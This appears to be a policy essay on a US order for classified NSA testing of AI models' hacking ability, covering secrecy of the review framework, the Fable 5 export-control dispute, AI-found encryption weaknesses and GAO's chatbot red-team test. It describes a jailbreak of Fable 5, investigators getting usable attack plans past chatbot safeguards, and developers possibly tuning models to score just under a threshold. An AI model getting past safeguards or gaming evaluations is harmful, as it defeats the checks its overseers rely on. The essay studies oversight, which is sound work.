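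Critics doubt that the scheme is voluntary even now. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls this an implicit threat to every developer. The order contains no penalty for refusing, so the pressure on a company depends on how officials use their other powers. The order also creates no enforceable rights, so a developer that disagrees with the NSA's decision cannot sue under it.

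### The path of one model

Larch, a fictional company, has trained a model that is very good at finding software flaws. It plans to give the model to a group of banks and hospitals on October 31 and to the public some weeks later. The table shows how the model would move through the process. "Classified" means that disclosure could be a crime, while "unpublished" means only that the White House has chosen not to release the information.

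| Step | What the order settles | What outsiders cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Larch asks whether its model is covered | A developer may ask while the model is still under development | Unpublished: what Larch must hand over and how long an answer takes |
| Officials run the benchmark | It measures hacking ability | Classified: the tasks and the scoring |
| The NSA director compares the result with the threshold | Who decides, and whom the director consults | Classified: the threshold |
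| Larch hears the outcome | Officials share assessments "as appropriate" | Unpublished: how much a developer normally learns |
| The government examines the model | It gets up to 30 days, with protection for Larch's secrets | Unpublished: the security terms |
| Larch and officials choose trusted partners | They choose together | Unpublished: the criteria and the names |
| Larch releases the model | It needs no licence | Unpublished: what happens if officials object |

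Under the order, developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", so Larch would hand its model over on October 1 at the earliest. News reports often describe the window instead as 30 days before public release. The order does not specify how long the partners should have the model before the public gets it.

The 30 days also apply only to models already covered, but officials need access to a model to find out whether it is covered. The order sets no time limit for this first test. If the test took ten days, Larch would have to submit the model in September, shorten the government's examination or postpone the release.

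At a White House meeting in August, officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A late test is more likely to cover the version that customers get, but it leaves the developer less time to fix any problems the testers find.

The designation identifies the best defensive tools as well as the most dangerous models. Trusted partners can use a designated model to find and repair flaws in their own systems before criminals have anything as good. In the same order, Trump told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get such tools, including covered models where appropriate.

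Early access is valuable, so companies have reason to care who chooses the partners. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, quoted by Tom's Hardware, warned that the government could use that choice against companies it is in conflict with. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving one political party early access before an election and denying it to the other. Neither offers evidence that this has happened, but without published criteria or names, an outsider could not tell a biased choice from a fair one.

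### The framework that only participants may read

On August 3 a White House official told Axios that the framework had been finished by the deadline. The order does not classify the framework, but the official said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft.

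Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials went through the framework the next day with invited companies, including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller firms. One person familiar with the briefing said only a handful of companies were in the room. The government has not published a list of attendees.

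Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people briefed on these meetings. They told Axios that a covered model must be closed, meaning its developer keeps the weights private. It must also have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk, but the framework doesn't clearly define either condition. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed records of who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part.

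Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) took "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the framework would address the risk from models that companies use internally before release, which many earlier proposals missed. But the order also requires precautions against insiders when the government gets access to a model, so the restriction might apply to government employees instead.

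### Why open models are outside it

The order does not distinguish between open and closed models, but the framework as leaked would. If two models had the same hacking score, it would treat one more leniently if its developer planned to publish the weights. From a safety point of view, this is the wrong way round, since nobody can recall an open model after its release.

The exclusion makes more sense for Chinese developers, who have little reason to submit their models to the NSA. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for China's leading open models. He described it as a way to cooperate with developers before release, while officials negotiate limits on Chinese models separately. His account does not explain why an American company shouldn't submit an open model before publishing it.

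Politics may partly explain the exclusion. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed to fear a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, thought the exclusion could help Chinese open-source companies (Axios, *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

### The companies left out

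People in the industry told Semafor that firms that officials did not brief may decline to take part because they do not know what they would be agreeing to (*White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*, 2026). Companies that work with open weights told Nolan they were unsure whether they could submit a model. Some worried that customers would come to prefer closed models that seemed to have the government's approval.

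On September 9, a group of 28 organizations from the left and right asked Trump to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which led the group with the Center for Democracy and Technology, argued that showing the rules only to the largest companies could entrench those companies. Stan (2026) made the same argument that day in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*.

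Being left out also spares a company the 30-day review. A developer whose models are far below the threshold probably loses little by it for now. The harm is greater for a company that is about to catch up with the leaders. It may need secure storage, access records and staff controls that take months to set up, but it cannot prepare them without knowing the requirements. The three companies that commented on the draft could start preparing before the framework was finished.

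On August 7, the watchdog group Protect Democracy used the Freedom of Information Act to ask four agencies for the text of the framework, the names of participating companies and the legal basis. It had received no records by September 1, when it asked a court to compel their release by the end of the month. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) argues that the order classifies only the method for deciding which models are covered, not the rules for early access or for choosing partners.

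In August, officials told companies that they would hold a public event later that month to promote the framework. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

### Tasks, threshold and procedure

The White House has not publicly explained why it is keeping the framework private, and it did not answer when Semafor asked. The order gives no reason for classifying the benchmark either. Semafor's *View* column suggests that the scheme's real purpose is to give the government a head start on what new models can do. That could help its hacking operations and defences, which any government would want to keep private. This is a good reason to hide what the NSA learns from a model, but a weaker reason to hide how a company submits one.

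The case for secrecy is strongest for the benchmark's tasks. If a task uses a software flaw that nobody has fixed, publishing it would show attackers how to break in. Even harmless tasks could reveal which systems the government most fears losing. But officials could keep the tasks out of models' training data without classifying them, simply by keeping them private, as OpenAI did with its nuclear questions. They could also release old tasks once the flaws were fixed.

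Publishing the threshold carries less risk. An adversary would learn almost nothing from knowing that the threshold is 60% without seeing the tasks. A description in words, such as "can break into a defended company network without help", would reveal more about what worries the government but would also be more useful to developers. The main danger is that a company might adjust its model to score just below a known threshold. AI companies already accept a similar risk when they publish their own warning levels.

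Companies that take the test most often may also be able to infer a secret threshold. Suppose scores run from 0 to 100 and a company learns each model's score and whether it was covered. If a model with 50 points is not covered and one with 75 is, the threshold is above 50 and no higher than 75. A score at the midpoint of the remaining range halves it, so four such scores could narrow the range from 100 points to about six. Companies can't choose their scores this precisely, and officials may not share them or may move the threshold. Still, a developer that submits several models a year could learn roughly where the threshold is, while a newcomer would have to guess.

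Publishing the procedure would do the least harm. Officials have not classified the framework, a step that would have required them to identify some damage from its release. Secrecy also would not stop companies from exploiting the framework's loopholes, because the companies best placed to do so have already been briefed.

Some details deserve protection. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers, so officials have good reason to hide where they keep the models and how they guard them. A list of trusted partners could also show a thief where to look for an unreleased model. The government could remove these details and publish the rest. The 28 organizations accept that there may be legitimate reasons to withhold some portions of the framework, but they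 want to see its standards, requirements and structure.

### What became of nuclear testing

Three days after the order, Trump replaced Biden's October 2024 memorandum, ending Biden's instructions on nuclear testing. Section 3(f) of the new memorandum, which the White House published, also rescinds the guidance associated with the old one.

The new memorandum gives the Energy Department other work, such as planning secure computing centres and developing AI for national security missions. Executive Order 14409 does not fill the gap, because its benchmark covers only hacking and the order does not name the Energy Department among the agencies that are to build the benchmark.

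The memorandum does call for another kind of testing, mainly of whether the government's own systems are reliable and secure. The NSA director and the intelligence chiefs had until October 3 to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security work, and a separate plan was to include an AI test range. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption.

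Nuclear tests of commercial models may nevertheless continue. The NNSA began testing Claude before Biden signed his memorandum, so it evidently did not need a presidential order. The new memorandum's classified annex could also contain instructions about them. But no published presidential order now requires the tests or the yearly assessment of them that Biden wanted.

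## June to December 2026: what the secret tests have led to

The NSA does not appear to have published a score from its classified benchmark or named a model that crossed the threshold. Public knowledge of how officials use secret tests comes from a handful of official statements, a few named people and a larger number of anonymous sources. The most serious claims come from the anonymous sources.

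### Mythos and the classified systems

On June 11, nine days after Trump signed his order, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia told a committee hearing that an AI tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Warner cited as his source General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force. Later that month an anonymous US official gave the news agency AP a more modest account, saying that Anthropic's Mythos model had found certain vulnerabilities within hours but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

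An intruder who finds a flaw still has to reach the flawed program, which is hard on a network with no internet connection, and then turn the flaw into an attack that works there. A model that reads a program's code may find flaws that no outsider could reach. Neither Warner nor the official described what access Mythos started with, how many systems it examined or how serious the flaws were. The official's account is safer to rely on because it claims less and because Warner was repeating someone else. But both accounts could be true, since the official did not rule out that Mythos exploited the flaws later.

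The agencies ran the exercise through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software with Mythos. It tested the government's computers more than the model. In a practice network, testers can plant flaws and calculate what share of them a model finds. Nobody knows how many flaws a real network has, so the exercise could show that Mythos was good at finding them but not how many it missed. It also produced a list of flaws in classified systems, which officials would need to keep secret at least until someone had repaired them.

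### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On the evening after Warner spoke, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could no longer let any foreign national use them without the government's permission, even one who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos 5, with safeguards that passed questions about hacking and biology to a weaker model. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers.

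The letter cited national security but gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. The government attributed the discovery to a trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*).

Anthropic replied that it had seen the technique demonstrated, and that it exposed a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. It said that thousands of hours of red-teaming, some of it with the US government and UK AISI, had not turned up a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Business Today's *US tells Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, Mythos 5 access* quotes Anthropic more fully, including its complaint that officials had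 given it only verbal evidence. The company supported a government role in blocking unsafe models, but argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a product, no developer could release anything. More than 100 security specialists asked the government to reverse the directive, writing that the Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws.

Anthropic's uplift argument was that a jailbreak adds little danger if it only unlocks what people can already get elsewhere. This is convincing for the flaws in the demonstration, but the technique may be able to do more than the demonstration showed. If it also worked on harder targets, it would have given the public something close to Mythos 5. Testers could settle the question by giving the same hard tasks to the jailbroken Fable 5, Mythos 5 and the best rival model. If Fable 5 did no better than the rival, Anthropic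 was right, and if it came close to Mythos 5, the officials had good reason to worry. Neither side appears to have published such a comparison.

On June 26, the Commerce Department eased the restrictions on Mythos 5 for government-approved organizations, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ended the dispute with a letter, which Ghaffary and Eastland describe in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. He wrote that Anthropic had pledged to "proactively deter and address security risks" and would work with the government on standards for future models. He announced publicly that his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", although Trump's order four weeks earlier had disclaimed any authority to require such approval.

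The classified benchmark was not due until August, so it probably did not prompt the directive. The episode is better evidence of how officials act on findings they will not put in writing. They also cut off parts of the NSA from Mythos 5, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*.

OpenAI was more accommodating. On June 26 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company would first offer its new GPT-5.6 model only to partners the administration had approved, as the government had requested. OpenAI said this kind of process should not "become the long-term default", and released the model to the public in July.

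### The NSA's access and its costs

On August 27, Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference in Bethesda, Maryland, "We want access to all the models." He did not say which companies were taking part in the new testing programme, or whether any had given the agency an unreleased model.

Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* notes that "access" could mean several things. The NSA might use a model through the company's own service, run a copy on government computers or receive a model to test the security of classified networks. None of these necessarily involves testing whether the model is dangerous. The agency can download open models without permission, so Kosiba's wish mainly concerns closed ones.

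The NSA also has uses for a model that is good at hacking. Current and former officials told the New York Times in August that the agency was trying out versions of Mythos on the defences of US military networks and assessing how well the model could find weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The NSA director therefore decides whether a model's hacking ability is high enough to concern the government while running an agency that looks for ways to use that ability. The agency's work makes it well qualified to measure the ability, but also gives it a reason to want a long time to examine a model before anyone else has it.

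Testing on classified systems is expensive, partly because the agencies need their own supply of AI chips. In May, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a shortage of these chips had made it harder for the CIA and the NSA to test or use the newest models. A shortage can delay tests and also distort their results, because a model often solves more problems when it has more computing time. A tester with too few chips may therefore underestimate what a well-equipped attacker could do with the model.

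The Washington Sun reported in September that the NSA's tests cost billions of dollars. No official figure appears to be public. Even one billion dollars would be 100 times CAISI's yearly budget, and it is hard to explain that much spending by salaries and practice networks. The claim is more plausible if it includes chips and secure data centres, which the agencies would also use for other work.

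### Weaknesses in encryption

AI companies also test how good their models are at cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret. Much of the internet's security depends on calculations that are easy to do and, as far as anyone knows, extremely hard to reverse. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies and the administration had been discussing this work privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei, a co-founder of Axios, does not name his sources.

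An invented example shows how a code can be weak before anyone has broken it. Suppose the best known attack takes 2¹¹² steps, and a very fast computer can do a billion billion steps a second. The attack would take about 165 million years. A model then finds a shortcut that takes 2⁹⁰ steps. The same computer would need 39 years, but a thousand of them would need two weeks. The testers could check the shortcut on a much shorter key without reading any real messages. The code would still be safe from most criminals, but not from a government that could afford the thousand computers.

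The NSA responded by asking OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, the New York Times reported on December 3, citing anonymous people familiar with the matter. According to Faisal's summary, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026), the agency made the request some weeks before the Times report and wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it. VandeHei also reports a request to pause, and adds that it is unclear whether all the companies complied. The NSA did not immediately respond to questions about the request, according to AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026).

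On December 2, the NSA publicly told agencies with national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods meant to withstand both quantum and ordinary computers. It also told them to isolate and monitor any system they could not fix at once, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. It cited discoveries by AI companies as a reason. The same day, the NSA and two other government offices said that recent advances in AI "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to encryption.

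Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, then confirmed more than the Americans had. He told the Financial Times that there had been a discovery and that it was new and "valid", according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. He too saw no immediate danger.

On December 5, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that each company's researchers, working separately, had discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods the internet relies on while they were testing unreleased models. Because the flaws lie in the mathematics itself, they have always existed. The companies had promptly reported them to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

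The White House circulated the statement with one from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who called cooperation between the companies and the government "essential". An anonymous official told Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (*The world is not ending*, 2026) that bank accounts were not being drained and nobody needed to hoard food.

These weaknesses are separate from the results in the papers Anthropic published on November 30, two days before the warnings. Those papers concern lattice cryptography, which relies on problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions and underlies some post-quantum methods. One paper describes a theoretical attack that would need a quantum computer, and independent cryptographers judged it impractical. According to the joint statement, the secret weaknesses do not affect the US post-quantum standards. Anyone who confused the secret weaknesses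 with the published results might distrust post-quantum methods just as the NSA was urging everyone to adopt them.

### A test that creates a secret

In a nuclear test, the government knows the secret before the test begins, whereas in the encryption tests the companies' models helped to find something the companies had not known. The NSA would be unlikely to say whether it already knew. Grading the encryption tests also requires no secret answer key, because anyone can check whether a method decrypts a message. Even when the questions, the answer key and the grader are all public, the result may be too dangerous to publish.

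Testers therefore have to decide how well to protect a test before they know its result. If the researchers work on an ordinary company network, the record of a discovery will be there before anyone knows it is sensitive. A company that seriously tests this ability has to limit access and guard the records from the start, even though most attempts will probably find nothing.

The government also had less legal control over this secret than over a nuclear one. A private company's discovery about codes is not Restricted Data, and officials cannot classify it under the ordinary rules unless the government gains control of it. This may be why officials asked the companies to pause instead of ordering them to.

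Just knowing that a test succeeded helps an adversary. A mathematician is more likely to spend a year on a problem after hearing that someone has solved it, and an AI company can set many copies of a model to work on it at once. The warnings narrowed the search further. Officials and companies told people to move to post-quantum methods and said those methods were unaffected, which pointed to the older methods being replaced. They could hardly have avoided this, since people have to know which systems to change.

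But keeping quiet also does harm. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, so they gather more messages each month that a future attack could open. Despite the silence, alarming rumours spread that AI models were close to solving P versus NP, a mathematical problem with consequences for encryption, and cryptocurrency prices plunged amid the warnings.

The secret must now be kept until enough people have changed their systems. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish changing their own systems in the first half of 2027, and their critical systems earlier. Both brought the date forward from several years away. Organizations with older equipment and fewer engineers will probably take longer.

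### Whether to pause the research

VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work. A pause would reduce this risk, because nobody can steal discoveries the companies haven't made. Philip Reiner, head of the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, told CBS News that the companies had disclosed the weaknesses responsibly and that they need to secure their models like "national security assets".

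Anthropic and OpenAI argued the opposite in their joint statement. They said that people come to trust codes that survive repeated attempts to break them, and that finding a weakness early gives defenders time to act. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. AFP took the statement to mean that the companies were continuing their tests. The companies did not say so directly, and they could have continued with the small team that the NSA reportedly wanted.

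The better policy depends on how an adversary would most likely learn of a weakness. If rival researchers are only a few months behind, defenders mostly just lose those months in a pause. If rivals could get the discovery only by theft, a pause protects it. But a thief who copied the model could repeat the research, so a pause would achieve little unless the company also secured the weights. Confining the work to a small team has the same limitation, though fewer people could leak the method.

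### Models the administration reportedly stopped

On December 6, VandeHei reported that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". He wrote that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and occasionally slows their release, somewhat like "a secret regulatory regime". He named no model, official or legal authority. In *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*, published by The Next Web that afternoon, Constantin (2026) repeated the claim and noted that the outlet had not independently verified it. Neither the government nor any developer appears to have confirmed it.

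The wording doesn't specify whether officials rejected the models for release to the public, for release to trusted partners or for the government's own use. "Several" might also include the three models whose restrictions were public in June (Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6), in which case the report reveals much less than it seems to. If it refers to other models, officials have intervened more often than was publicly known.

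Trump's order gives officials no power to reject a model. The known and reported interventions differ in how far they fit its voluntary terms.

| Intervention | Source | Could the developer refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Official statements by Lutnick and Anthropic | No |
| Limited first release of GPT-5.6 | Altman, by name | Probably, but the request came within two weeks of the directive against Anthropic |
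| Pause in cryptography research | Anonymous sources | Apparently, since officials only asked |
| "Several" models rejected or pulled back | VandeHei, who names no source | Unknown |

If officials did reject other models, they must have relied on the developer's consent or on some law other than the order. Acting with consent would comply with the order, as long as developers still felt free to refuse after the June directive.

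VandeHei calls the administration's approach "smart, proactive thinking", and there are good reasons for officials to work quietly. If they publicly rejected an unreleased model, thieves would learn that it was worth stealing, and if they explained why, thieves would learn what it could do. Companies may also report a worrying result sooner if they do not expect it to be in the news the next day. The encryption talks stayed secret for months, and the NSA had advice ready for the public when it issued its warning. VandeHei's argument that only the NSA has the skill and staff to red-team the best models is an overstatement, given the work of CAISI and UK AISI, but the NSA probably knows more than either about breaking codes.

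The June directive is the best argument against quiet intervention. Anthropic published its objections within hours, so outside specialists could judge and dispute the government's case. If Anthropic had agreed to withdraw the models privately, outsiders could not have noticed a mistake. Other developers also would not have learned which ability had worried officials, and might have built models with the same ability.

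Congress has the same difficulty, because it cannot tell whether a voluntary system is working without knowing how often officials go beyond it. At least one senator was uneasy about the loss of information as early as June. The *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026) raised with two White House officials reports that CAISI had to stop publishing its findings on frontier models.

The encryption case supports hiding the method of an attack, and perhaps the weakness itself while defenders prepare, but it is a poor precedent for hiding whether officials have stopped a model. In December officials publicly disclosed that a serious weakness existed without explaining how to use it. Disclosing the number of models they had held back would help an attacker far less than that announcement.

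## 2023 to 2026: ways to check a test that cannot be published

Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, published *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026) about two weeks after President Trump ordered the classified benchmark. Hickok wrote that smaller companies, researchers and journalists would have no way to know what the threshold is, how officials set it or how consistently they apply it. Hickok accepted that classifying the benchmark keeps adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. But agencies that approve drugs or judge the safety of cars publish at least some of their criteria and keep records that courts or independent experts can examine later. Trump's order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government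 for Congress.

Each of Hickok's complaints calls for different evidence. Publishing a number would reveal the threshold. Someone would have to read the tasks and the reasoning behind the number to judge how officials set it, and compare how officials treated several companies to judge whether they were consistent.

Some of this evidence could be public. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026), a policy consultant, accepted that it is reasonable for a government to review models before release, but wanted officials to describe in unclassified terms which abilities trigger a review. Export controls on encryption are a precedent, because officials published the key length at which the rules began to apply but kept their methods of assessment secret. De Mooy also wanted officials to publish how many models they reviewed each year, how long the reviews took and how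 they ended. A developer that disagreed with a decision would get written reasons and could appeal to another part of the government.

An adversary would learn very little from these disclosures. But readers would have to trust the agency's figures, and they could not tell from a yearly count whether a test measures the right thing, because judging that requires having seen the test.

### Assessors from outside the NSA

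In October 2026 Mingyan Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, proposed that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres to assess the benchmark, because the NSA director both sets and applies the standard. Such centres, which include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, are private organizations that do long-term research for a government sponsor. They already have secure buildings and specialists in AI and hacking. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the companies whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

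An assessor with access to the test could re-mark a sample of old answers, which might catch a mistake like the confusion of Fahrenheit and Celsius in the varnish example. It could also submit one model twice under different names and compare the verdicts. The model would have to be well above or below the threshold, because a model exactly at the threshold would get different verdicts about half the time by chance alone.

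The centres are less independent of the government than of the AI companies. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which would choose the assessors and already pays them. Liu sees an advantage in the centres' working relationships with the agencies that run the benchmark, but an assessor may also be reluctant to embarrass a regular customer. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, a separate proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, praises such centres for both their objectivity and their "alignment with government priorities". Such an assessor would probably be better at finding a wrong answer in the key than at challenging a decision its sponsor wanted.

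Liu acknowledges that another layer of review takes time and money. The added time and expense would matter most if the centres reviewed every model within the 30-day window. If they reviewed the benchmark once and then checked a few decisions a year, no release would have to wait for them. But their findings would be classified too, so the public would learn only what the agencies chose to release.

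### Keeping the questions and the model apart

An outside tester normally has to show its questions to the company or get a copy of the company's model. A secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer, can make both unnecessary. It hides its data even from the computer's owner and produces a signed record of which program is running.

OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes software for this purpose, tried the method in 2024 with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial. Each side first prepared a fake version of its secret material. A researcher wrote the test program using the fakes, and both sides read and approved the code. They then encrypted the real material and sent it to the enclave. The enclave ran the test, returned the result to the people allowed to see it and shut down.

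The partners ran the trial with GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a biology dataset, so it involved nothing secret. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes, of which moving the data and computing the result took 71 seconds.

Google DeepMind later let two outside groups, AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute, test its Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite model this way using unreleased questions. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the questions or the responses. In March 2026 CAISI (2026) announced a research agreement with OpenMined on tests whose models or questions must stay confidential, including for national security.

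An enclave could help with the complaint about consistency, because its signed records could show an auditor that officials ran the same test on two companies' models, but not whether the test is good. An agency would also have to approve the hardware for classified questions, which may be difficult because researchers have found ways to extract data from earlier enclaves.

### Members of Congress and auditors

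Members of Congress can hear secrets in closed briefings, but the agency chooses what to tell them, and few of them could grade a hacking test. They also cannot publish the evidence. After Senator Warner's claim in June about the classified systems, outsiders could not tell whether his account or the unnamed official's narrower one was right.

Auditors can read the records of a secret test. In 2018 GAO published a report on the security of American weapons against hackers, based partly on secret tests. The report did not identify the weapons or their flaws, but Federal Times' *Are Pentagon weapons systems vulnerable to cyberattacks?* quotes its finding that a team of two got into one weapon system in an hour and had full control of it within a day. Readers learned that the problem was serious without learning how to exploit the flaws, though one case does not show how common such failures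 were.

GAO could audit the NSA's benchmark in a similar way. It could compare every score with every decision and report whether officials had treated all models above the threshold alike, without publishing the scores or the threshold. This would almost completely answer the complaint about consistency.

GAO would need cooperation from the NSA, which might resist, and staff to do the work. It has accepted a request from Representative August Pfluger to study how extremists use AI, but it told MeriTalk that the study had to wait until staff were free. To add pressure, De Mooy suggests that an agency that fails to publish its required reports should have to notify Congress or an inspector general (an agency's internal watchdog), and that after repeated failures Congress should have to decide whether to renew the programme.

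### The chatbot test that GAO published in part

In spring 2026 GAO also ran its own test of AI models, in which investigators posed as ordinary users and asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for help planning attacks. Senator Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire had requested the study. The report, dated October 16 and released on November 18, leaves out the prompts, the attack instructions and which chatbot produced each result. Kevin Walsh, a GAO director, said there had been "rigorous internal debate" about whether to release the research, according to Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026).

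GAO chose the four chatbots by how widely people used them. It randomly assigned two to a scenario with a bomb meant to cause mass casualties and two to an attack on the electrical grid, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). The chatbots were the consumer versions of the time, including Claude 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026).

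All four chatbots' safeguards intervened at some point, for instance by refusing a request, but the investigators still got usable information from each in less than 12 hours. They combined it with outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans, then consulted experts and visited sites to check them. GAO judged the plans "largely viable". IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) lists some mistakes, including inaccurate maps and a proposed date when the expected event was not taking place.

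GAO agreed that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that readers should not compare the chatbots. Four successes in four attempts would still happen about 5% of the time if each attempt had only a 47% chance of success. The test is better evidence that the safeguards can fail than of how often they do, because one confirmed failure is enough to prove that they can.

GAO's test is weak evidence of uplift because it had no control group. Anthropic objected that GAO had not established what its investigators could have done without a model, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). GAO wrote that the details were "not novel" and that many were on the internet. It argued that the danger lay in speed, because the chatbots helped produce plans in hours that could otherwise have taken weeks or months, according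 to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026). The figure of weeks or months is an estimate, because nobody made the same plans with only a search engine. GAO replied that a controlled comparison would be useful but was outside the scope of its study.

OpenAI asked GAO to clarify which details had come from ChatGPT and which from the investigators. OpenAI also gave its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, the requests that had produced 325 of ChatGPT's responses, and reported that the newer model generally refused more of them or gave safer answers. OpenAI only replayed the old messages, so this result overstates the improvement if an investigator would have changed tactics after each new refusal. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, said that it applies different moderation to paid American accounts, the kind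 GAO had used, because they carry less risk. All four companies said they had improved their products since the tests.

Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* says that Anthropic told GAO it could not verify the findings without the omitted details, and asked for more information so that it could reproduce the results and perhaps improve its safeguards. GAO could give a company these details in private. In older covert tests described in GAO's *Investigative Operations*, investigators briefed the tested organization afterwards and suggested ways to fix any weaknesses. A private briefing would let a company repair its model, but other researchers still could not check GAO's judgement that the plans would work.

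### Answer keys that nobody can read

*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposed publishing dangerous questions with their answers scrambled, so that the answer key could be public without being readable. The scrambling uses a hash function, which turns any text into a string of characters called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, but nobody knows a practical way to turn a hash back into the text. Websites store passwords this way so that they can check what a user types without keeping the password itself.

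In Bricman's scheme, several experts write questions with short, exact answers and hash the answers. An organizer sends each expert the others' questions. The experts answer those they can and hash their answers in the same way. The organizer keeps a question only if enough experts answered it and their hashes match, then publishes the questions and hashes. A developer can put the questions to its model, hash the model's answers and compare them with the published hashes.

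The organizer therefore never learns any of the answers. The comparison catches most individual mistakes in the key but would miss a mistake that all the experts shared.

The scheme fails if an attacker can guess the answer. If a question asks for a whole number between 1 and 10,000, the attacker can hash each number until one result matches the published hash. With an ordinary hash function, a computer might manage a million tries a second and test all 10,000 numbers in a hundredth of a second. Bricman therefore recommends a deliberately slow function, which can be set to take about a minute per try on one processor core. The table shows how long it would take to try every possible answer.

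| Possible answers | Ordinary function, one core | Slow function, one core | Slow function, 1,000 cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 seconds | 7 days | 10 minutes |
| 1 million | 1 second | 1.9 years | 17 hours |
| 1 trillion | 12 days | 1.9 million years | 1,900 years |

The slow function alone barely protects the 10,000 numbers. Trying them all would take one core 167 hours, which would cost an attacker about $8 at a rental price of five cents per core-hour. Longer answers give far more protection. If the question asks for three such numbers at once, there are a trillion possible answers, and the slow function makes trying them all impractical.

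But Bricman points out that an attacker can use a model to rank the possible answers and try the most plausible first. If the right answer is among the first hundred, the slow function delays the attacker by less than two hours, however many answers are possible. Hashed keys therefore become less safe as models improve.

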